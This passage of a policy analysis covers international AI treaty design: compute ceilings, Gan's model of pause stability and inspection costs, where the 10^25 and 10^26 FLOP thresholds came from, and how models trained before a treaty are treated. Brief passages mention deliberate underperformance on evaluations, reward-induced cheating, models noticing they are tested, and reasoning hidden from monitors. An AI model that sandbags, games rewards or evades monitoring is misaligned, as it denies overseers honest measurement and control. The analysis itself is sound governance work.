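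The superintelligence draft would give up the lead that a research ban alone would preserve, because it combines the ban with a compute ceiling. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the compute used to train several existing models, including China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. New American and Chinese models would have to stay under the same limit. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so an American developer could not use a secret technique to stay ahead. The leader would keep some advantage for as long as its older models stayed in use.

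The draft bans research so that better methods don't weaken the compute ceiling. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it about sevenfold.

A cap on growth rates preserves the ratio between the two states but lengthens the follower's wait. The follower needs two and a half years to reach the leader's present size if it grows 2.5-fold a year, but nearly six if it grows 50% a year. A follower would have good reason to call such a cap a freeze, even though the same limit applies to both states.

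The published proposal closest to a growth cap applies only to the United States. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for improving their models. If two states adopted the same shares, the ratio between their research budgets would stay equal to the ratio between their total compute.

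A licensing system run by incumbents can widen their lead, because they can approve themselves quickly and keep others waiting. So far critics have raised this concern mostly about companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. A treaty could raise the same problem between states. The superintelligence draft starts with a two-member governing council, the United States and China, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A French developer planning a run in that range would need approval from a regime controlled by its two strongest competitors.

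A fixed numerical threshold gives officials less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project argues that, in domestic regulation, a compute limit affects every frontier company alike, while a regulator who judges each company's risk can punish one it dislikes without anyone being able to prove bias. States that issue licences may prefer the flexibility of judging each case, but a state that expects those judgements to go against it would be safer with a fixed threshold.

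Leads are most likely to reverse when the leader accepts a restriction that the follower escapes. Suppose only training runs above 10^26 FLOP need a licence, and approval takes eight months. A leader that was six months ahead would fall two months behind, at least until the follower's own runs reached the threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI in their research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. If the United States alone adopted that rule, its researchers would have to use weaker models than researchers in a rival state six months behind could use.

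### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

Gan, whose game of a mutual pause appeared earlier, also modelled how quickly a follower catches up. His model covers the period in which AI takes over AI research. It starts with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from one to the other in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

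follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a share δ of the remaining gap, and Gan sets δ at 10.6%. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, although it was only six months behind. Diffusion slows down as the gap closes, because the follower has less and less left to copy, and its own research has to finish the job. Gan gives a formula for the simple case in which research speed stays constant:

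catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the lead is six months and the follower takes 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9. The follower closes about 17% of the original gap per month at first and about 3% per month at the end.

Gan calculated the 81% from two AI Futures Project estimates rather than measurements, so it is not evidence of how much Chinese developers actually copy. The project estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

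The six-month lag looks reasonable, since Brookings puts China's best models "several months or more" behind. The 12-month figure is much less certain, because the superintelligence draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

### A frozen gap that buys less time

If both countries pause together, neither improves its models, so the gap in capability stays the same. But they keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement in the second year would have far more compute for its secret programme than one that broke it on the first day, so it would reach the leader's frozen level in less time. The leader would therefore have less time to find out and respond.

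This response window determines how much inspection the agreement needs. In Gan's game, where a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but falls back to 1.0 if the rival does. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%:

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

With a 12-month window, inspectors can have the required 32% chance of finding a secret programme even if finding one would take them 31 months on average. With a shorter window they have to work faster, which costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

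| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Inspection cost per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months and cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. The agreement survives past that point because too little of Gan's 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts.

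A research ban would therefore freeze the gap in capability while the security it gave the leader declined. A leader that signed to preserve its position would have to renegotiate within a couple of years or find cheaper ways to inspect. Gan also finds that the agreement lasts longer, through month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it. The pause is then safer, so cheating is less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more to keep it.

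All these dates come from a scenario with assumed inputs and change a lot when those inputs do. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, the last date moves up from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The same shift occurs if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Epoch AI's figure for chip sales growth, about 2.5-fold a year, is lower than the fourfold growth Gan assumes and would push the date later.

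Gan assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive defeat, which is also open to question. In his simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower cheats loses its lead but still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore gains little from cheating if all that matters is reaching that milestone first, but Gan's assumption is much more plausible if a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival's systems.

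### What if the follower is stronger than assumed?

Without learning anything from the leader, Gan's follower does research only as fast as the leader would on 1.7% of the leader's compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that China has a much larger share than that, with the United States having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

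Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would do research a third as fast. Gan's own follower works at 13% of the leader's speed. He also tried followers at 27% and 42%, with less diffusion so that they still kept pace at the start. The 27% follower would catch a halted leader in 9.1 months, and cooperation would be possible only until month 8.0. The 42% follower would catch up in 7.6 months, with cooperation possible only until month 2.5. On Parrack's national figures, the agreement would therefore last well under a year, and on his company figures it might not start.

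In the extreme case, the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that at Gan's baseline cost, but an agreement could begin at half that cost. This case also removes diffusion entirely, so the drop in catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4 shows the effect of making the follower self-sufficient, not just of giving it equal compute.

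Parrack himself is less worried about the American lead. He thinks it rests on compute rather than a few months of research, so the United States could slow down and still do research faster than China, or run far more AI systems. Anthropic likewise calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. If they are right, a fixed ceiling on training runs would hurt the leader more than a temporary pause would, because it would stop the leader from using its extra chips to train larger models than its rival. The leader could still use those chips for research and for serving customers.

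Reducing diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time when the follower depends on it. Halving diffusion raises that time from 12 to 14.9 months, and Gan's formula gives about 20 months with no diffusion, if the follower's own research stays as weak as he assumes. The leader could reduce diffusion by protecting its models from theft and distillation, which would give it more time to respond to cheating.

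The follower would see the same measures as an attempt to keep it behind. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over the AI industry. Tighter security would make a pause easier to enforce but might make China less willing to join one.

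A pause also ends sooner when the follower expects to gain less from it. If the leader expects 60% of the control over advanced AI instead of half, the follower is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. If the leader expects 45%, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. A leader that wants a long pause may therefore have to give the follower a larger share.

The follower might demand to catch up before the pause begins. If the two countries are level, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so whether the agreement holds depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, Gan's agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it takes only six, the agreement cannot start. Parity would resolve the Chinese objection but leave both countries less time to catch a breach.

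### Models the leader has not released

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. A ban that covered only released models would let the leader keep improving unreleased ones, so the AI Futures Project would extend a pause to internal models. One way to enforce this would be to require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Nobody could then train a new model, though companies might prepare training data for use after the pause.

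A hidden lead could make a pause more stable in some ways. Gan calculates that an agreement can start only if the leader is at least 7.3 months ahead of a self-sufficient follower with half the leader's compute. If the leader is six months ahead in released models and its internal models add two more months, its lead is eight months and an agreement becomes possible. A follower also cannot distil a model it has no access to, although it might steal one.

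The follower, however, would have more to fear from the leader. Gan's main example assumes that the leader would need 12 months of secret progress to win decisively. If an undeclared model had already given the leader six months of that progress, the follower would have only six months to respond, less than the critical 6.89 months. On these figures, a follower that suspected such a model would refuse to sign.

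The leading state could reassure the lagging one by declaring its internal models, and sharing test scores would reveal fewer secrets than a full inspection. The AI Futures Project suggests having outside evaluators measure internal models on a common index, partly with private tests that developers cannot prepare for. The two governments could use these scores to agree on the size of the gap before freezing it. They would also need safeguards against developers making their models underperform on purpose, since a leader that wanted to hide its strength would have a strong reason to do so.

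## How far do 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP anchor the negotiation?

Governments that negotiate a compute threshold will start with two numbers already used in AI rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26, and California, New York and South Korea have since adopted the same figure. These rules require developers to report on or test their models, but none limits how much compute developers can use to train them. The two numbers may still influence where a treaty sets such a limit.

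### Where the two figures came from

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Recital 111 defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

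The Commission can depart from the threshold in individual cases. Under Article 52, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold, and the Commission can place a model under the same duties on other grounds. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The EU could therefore move its threshold much faster than most treaties allow.

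The Act does not explain why it uses 10^25. When negotiators settled the text in December 2023, the Commission said the figure would capture the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was half of GPT-4's training compute.

Biden's order, signed two months earlier, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not explain how either number was chosen and described both as interim, until the Commerce Department set its own. The 10^26 threshold was five times GPT-4's compute, and no publicly known model exceeded it, so the government could introduce reporting without burdening current products. Similarly,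 a state can sign a treaty without giving up much if the limit is just above its own plans.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure survived in other rules:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk testing, incident reports | In force |
| US executive order | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
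| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Licence to export a closed model's weights | Rescinded May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports | Signed December 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act decree | 10^26 | Risk assessment and safety measures | In force since January 2026 |

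SB 53 repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which strongly suggests that California's drafters copied the 10^26 threshold from it. By then the threshold no longer lay above every model, since Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used more than 10^26 FLOP. South Korean officials nevertheless said in January 2026 that no model at home or abroad met their criteria, which include more than compute. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders could not easily check that claim.

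A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. A threshold that moves with the frontier, set at a tenth of the largest run so far, would capture about 15 new models a year. Epoch AI concluded that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds.

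In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) saw compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. A threshold used this way does not need to be as precise as one that limits how much compute developers may use.

### China has no official figure

China regulates AI mainly by how companies use it, and providers of public chatbots have to register them. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reached a certain threshold, but it didn't specify the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists a draft Chinese AI law among the rules that tie scrutiny to compute. Legal scholars, not the government, wrote that draft, and it didn't specify a compute level either.

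No Chinese law or official document appears to contain a threshold in FLOP. American federal law has had none since the Diffusion Framework ended. The two governments whose agreement matters most would therefore enter the talks without a national threshold to defend.

### Anchoring

An anchor affects what a person thinks is reasonable. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65, even though the wheel was plainly unrelated to the question.

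First offers have a similar effect in negotiations. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Galinsky and Mussweiler had business students negotiate the sale of a pharmaceutical plant and chose at random which side would open. The average price was $24.8 million when the seller made the first offer and $19.7 million when the buyer did. The effect disappeared when the person receiving the offer focused on the other side's alternatives or on their own target.

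Orr and Guthrie pooled such experiments in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006) and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the outcome. They took this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer raises the final price by about 50 cents. The effect was weaker when negotiators were experienced or had more information.

If the same held for powers of ten, opening at 10^26 instead of 10^25 would raise the final threshold about threefold. This is a loose extrapolation from people haggling over prices for an hour or so. Governments have months, specialist staff and their own estimates of what they would lose under each threshold, which should weaken an anchor. But few ministers know whether 10^25 operations is a lot, and people rely on an anchor most when they have little other information.

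The naval talks of 1921 produced a limit close to the opening offer, as anchoring would predict. Hughes proposed a ceiling of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and the treaty settled on 525,000. But his figure was also close to the tonnage that the navies would keep, so the outcome might have been much the same if someone else had made the first offer.

### Focal points

Each side settles on a focal point because it expects the other to do the same. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They only had to expect the other person to think of the station too, even if it was not a good place to meet. Schelling argued that open bargaining often ends at such a point, because a negotiator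 who retreats past a conspicuous number has no obvious place to stop.

This may be why every ceiling proposed so far is a power of ten. No technical fact makes 10^25 a better threshold than 4 × 10^25, but a delegation that asks for 4 × 10^25 invites the reply that it should be 3 or 5. Keeping to powers of ten prevents a lot of haggling but also rules out compromises, because the next step up from 10^25 is a tenfold increase, equal to about two and a half years of growth for the follower in the earlier examples.

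Focal points are much less effective when the parties want different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They asked pairs of people to pick the same Chicago building, either the famous Sears Tower or a little-known one, without communicating. When both would win the same prize, about nine in ten picked the Sears Tower. When one person would win $101 at the first building and $100 at the second, and their partner the reverse, only about six in ten did.

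States care far more about a tenfold difference in a threshold than those players cared about a dollar. In the worked examples, a leader with little fear of catastrophe preferred a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, while the follower preferred 10^25. Each could also cite a law that uses its preferred number. With two focal points available, each state may wait for the other to give in, as in Fearon's model. A conspicuous number is more likely to settle a smaller disagreement, such as whether the limit is 10^26 or 8 × 10^25.

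The threshold in a final agreement would suggest which effect was stronger. Anchoring would tend to leave it somewhere between the opening figure and what the parties would otherwise have chosen, perhaps at 3 × 10^25, whereas a focal point would put it exactly on a familiar number. Good estimates of what the parties would lose under each threshold should weaken an anchor, but a focal point can persist as long as each side still expects the other to settle there.

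### The pull of existing law

A threshold that is already in domestic law also has a practical advantage. A government whose statute uses 10^26 has officials who know how to apply it and companies that have planned around it. A treaty with the same number may need little new legislation.

Existing domestic laws favour 10^26 as the threshold for a treaty's reporting duty. The EU could join a treaty that required reports above 10^26 without changing its Act, since a state can normally be stricter at home than a treaty demands. South Korea would have to lower its own threshold to join one that required reports above 10^25. The EU would still have a reason to press for 10^25, because developers elsewhere would then face a duty that those selling in Europe already have.

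These figures are a weaker anchor for a ceiling on training than for a reporting requirement. No existing law forbids training above a certain size, so every party would need new legislation whatever the number. Even for reporting, states would have to check that they were counting the same compute. SB 53 counts training after the initial run, such as reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

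### Do treaty proposals cluster at the legal figures?

Four published treaty proposals name a ceiling, which allows a rough test of how strongly the legal figures act as anchors. The four, all from 2025 and cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the superintelligence draft by Scher and colleagues. Some also set a lower threshold, above which a run needs a licence or monitoring, and limit the speed of computing clusters.

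| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ceiling on cluster speed (FLOP per second) | Cluster licensing from (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

Scher and colleagues would also monitor clusters, but they define the limit as 16 H100 chips. They propose a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.

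None of the four proposals uses 10^26 FLOP, the most common figure in law, and their ceilings span a factor of 1,000. The evidence that 10^25 acts as an anchor is stronger. Two of the three lower levels match the EU's 10^25 threshold and serve a similar purpose, picking out runs for scrutiny, so the proposals may have borrowed the figure from the EU.

The match with the legal figures could also be chance. Three of the table's seven FLOP totals fall on 10^25 or 10^26. If someone drew seven numbers at random from the six powers of ten from 10^22 to 10^27, at least three would fall on one of those two figures about 43% of the time. The seven totals also come from only four groups, some of whom had probably read each other's work, so they are weak evidence either way.

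The numbers within two of the proposals suggest calculation. Dividing a FLOP total by a cluster's speed gives the time that the cluster would need to reach it. In Aguirre's proposal, both pairs give 10^7 seconds, or about four months:

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds

Both pairs of limits in the Miotti proposal give 10^8 seconds, or about three years. Each proposal seems to have fixed one set of limits and derived the other from a chosen run length. We can't tell from the arithmetic which set came first, so the 10^25 may still have come from the EU.

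Scher and colleagues based their ceiling on the compute of existing models rather than on any law. Their figures are the clearest evidence among the seven that drafters with a definite aim can ignore the numbers already in law. That may be harder for diplomats who must get a text through several legislatures.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The case for a 10^26 FLOP threshold was seriously weakened on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 had used less compute than that, and many considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that the total includes reinforcement learning and calls the news very bad for treaties that rely on compute.

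In Kaplan's account, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his article, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning, but a threshold on single runs does not count most of that.

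Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the forum post, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would cut this to about a third. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered the first model of that class but might miss an equally capable one trained a few months later. Nesov had also estimated 3 × 10^26 for the older Opus 4 models, but he now thinks some of them used less than 10^26. Outside estimates can evidently be wrong by a factor of three or more.

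American politicians and companies were already arguing about the figures. In October, under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. He warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the argument on 30 November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that this figure greatly overstates the gap, at least for Anthropic.

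### Who gains from keeping 10^26?

A 10^26 FLOP threshold most benefits developers that can build a strong model with less compute. Anthropic is one of them, but it has argued for a lower threshold since June. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said a threshold of 10^25 might affect his company more than most others because he believes it trains more efficiently. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he had regarded the 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point. He also said the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

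Sacks objects that a large company can afford the paperwork better than its smaller rivals, so Anthropic might gain from a rule that also burdens it. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June partly addresses this objection. It would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt until they grew. A treaty could not safely copy the financial test, because a government could run a secret project through a company with no revenue.

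Between states, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP could help an efficient leader. Suppose the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, and it can build a frontier model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP while the follower needs 2.4 × 10^26. The ceiling then stops the follower but doesn't constrain the leader, the opposite of its effect in the first worked example. A leader that knew this could present 10^26 as a sacrifice, and the follower would have trouble checking whether it was one.

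It is unclear whether the United States is in that position. DeepSeek trained R1 with far less than 10^26 FLOP, so Chinese developers have also learned to use less compute. If both countries can build the models they want with less than 10^26 FLOP, both could easily accept that ceiling, but it would do little to reduce the danger.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute

If compute no longer tracks capability well, a treaty could use another measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of training, so a lower loss means a better model. It sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before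 reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but had three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

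| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how they end pretraining. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could do this and still sell an equally good product after reinforcement learning. A capability score is harder to lower without weakening the product or lying to auditors.

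His third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also sees a risk that developers would use the delay to find better training methods. As evidence that stronger pretraining can make models safer, Kaplan compared four recent Claude models given the same later training. On a measure of misaligned behaviour where lower is better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He called this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

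A threshold based on loss would raise further problems between governments. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and its figures are on a different scale from Anthropic's. OpenAI's models score between about 0.7 and 0.9, while Anthropic's score between about 0.2 and 0.3. States would need a shared set of test documents that no developer had seen. The pace of change is also hard to predict. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one.

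Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, and developers would wait some days before using a new model in their own research. Governments could use these measures to decide when a developer may release or use a model, but the capability scores would come too late to help them decide whether a training run may start.

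## What happens to models trained before the treaty?

A limit on training applies only to new models, so negotiators must also decide how to treat existing ones. If owners can keep using them, a strict limit may protect the leader's advantage, because nobody else would be allowed to train a model as large as the leader's last one. The rule on existing models can therefore matter more to a state than where the threshold falls.

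Suppose the four states in the worked example have finished training runs of 3 × 10^26, 3 × 10^25, 3 × 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP when a treaty takes effect, and all keep their models. Each then trains a new model up to the ceiling if that would beat its old one. The table compares the training compute of the leader's old model with that of the best model each of the other states could have.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Leader to follower | Leader to smaller builder | Leader to distant state |
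|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10^25 | 10 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 10^24 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 300 to 1 |

If every state had to retire its models above the ceiling, all these ratios would end at 1 to 1. A leader that cared mainly about its lead would then oppose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but it might propose that ceiling if it could keep its old models.

Better methods would normally close such gaps. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after a little over five years the distant state could match the leader's old model with a run of 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that also bans research into better methods would prevent this.

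Any state with enough chips can run open-weight models, and the best of these are only about three months behind the best public closed models. This narrows the gaps between states, so exempting models trained before the treaty would mostly preserve leads in models that companies keep on their own servers, especially unreleased ones.

### The rules in the superintelligence draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has separate rules for new and old models:

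| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| New training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an old model, up to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed, with approval needed above 10^22 |
| Further training of an old model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Using an old model of any size | Allowed |

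The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so a developer could not pass off a new frontier run as a continuation of an old one. The post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP is tight. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would reach it in about three days, and it equals 0.03% of the compute used to train the leader's old model.

Under the draft's definitions, the cap applies to each training run separately, even when successive runs train the same model. But any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either government could stop a long series of such runs. Owners could also get more out of an old model without training it further, for example through better prompts, which the draft does not restrict. Its technical body would watch for such gains.

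Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before the treaty, partly because they see no way to stop them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many. Inspectors cannot recall published weights, but they can look for the large clusters needed to modify the models heavily. Scher and colleagues also wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they judged in August 2025 that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer.

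### Why the ceiling is below the frontier

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of thresholds. The goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws predict how well a model will predict text, but it is hard to work out from that what the model can do. They also assume that methods and data stay the same.

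Frontier models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had said they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

Even with a low ceiling, training could also become more efficient in the one to two years that the drafters imagined would pass before the agreement starts. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. New models could therefore be about as good as DeepSeek-R1, and possibly better, since the drafters think recent progress has been faster than threefold a year.

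MIRI considered a stricter aim of preventing anyone from ever training a better model than those that already exist, which might suit people who worry about jobs. MIRI's drafters instead aim to prevent superintelligence, and they set the threshold below the frontier because they cannot tell how far beyond the frontier the danger begins.

### Who gains from the draft's exemption?

The leading state gains most from the exemption for existing models, because its developers own the largest ones and nobody may build new ones to match them. The drafters list the American lead as one of the things their plan would give up, but the exemption would preserve much of it. Parties could access models they did not train only with the owner's consent.

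The owner's advantage could also grow without new training. One set of weights can run on as many chips as its owner has, and the draft lets chip production continue under monitoring. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which would let it run many more copies of an equally good model.

China gains too, since it keeps its own large models while states behind it are limited to models below 10^24 FLOP. The two countries would also control any change to the exemption. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave a council of 15 states the power to change the thresholds by majority vote, so states without large models might have tightened the cap on further training. In the later draft, either of the council's two founding members could veto such a change.

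Old models also give members a reason to stay in the treaty. A state that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and show that it could no longer run systems above the thresholds. If the leader left, it would lose the models that the treaty had let it keep.

### Five ways to treat old models

A treaty could be more generous than the draft or much harsher:

| Treatment of old models | Leading state | Following state | Distant state |
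|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Keeps the best models and can go on improving them | Keeps weaker models and can improve them | Relies on open models and bought services |
| Exemption with a cap on further training | Keeps the best models largely as they are | Keeps weaker models largely as they are | Relies on open models and bought services |
| Late licensing | Keeps the models that pass, but must open them to inspection | Faces the same checks on weaker models | Loses any service that fails |
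| Shared access | Loses exclusive use | Can use better models than its own | Gains the most |
| Retirement | Loses the most | Loses less and draws level | Loses services it relies on |

Full exemption would make the ceiling almost useless, since a developer could keep adding compute to an old model indefinitely. With late licensing, much depends on who issues the licences, because a follower with a vote could block the leader's best model on safety grounds, whether or not it believed the model was unsafe.

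Shared access could mean handing over the weights or selling use of the model on agreed terms, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Once another state has the weights, the owner cannot get them back or stop that state from modifying the model. Selling use of the model lets the owner keep the weights, but the owner can then cut off the other state's access.

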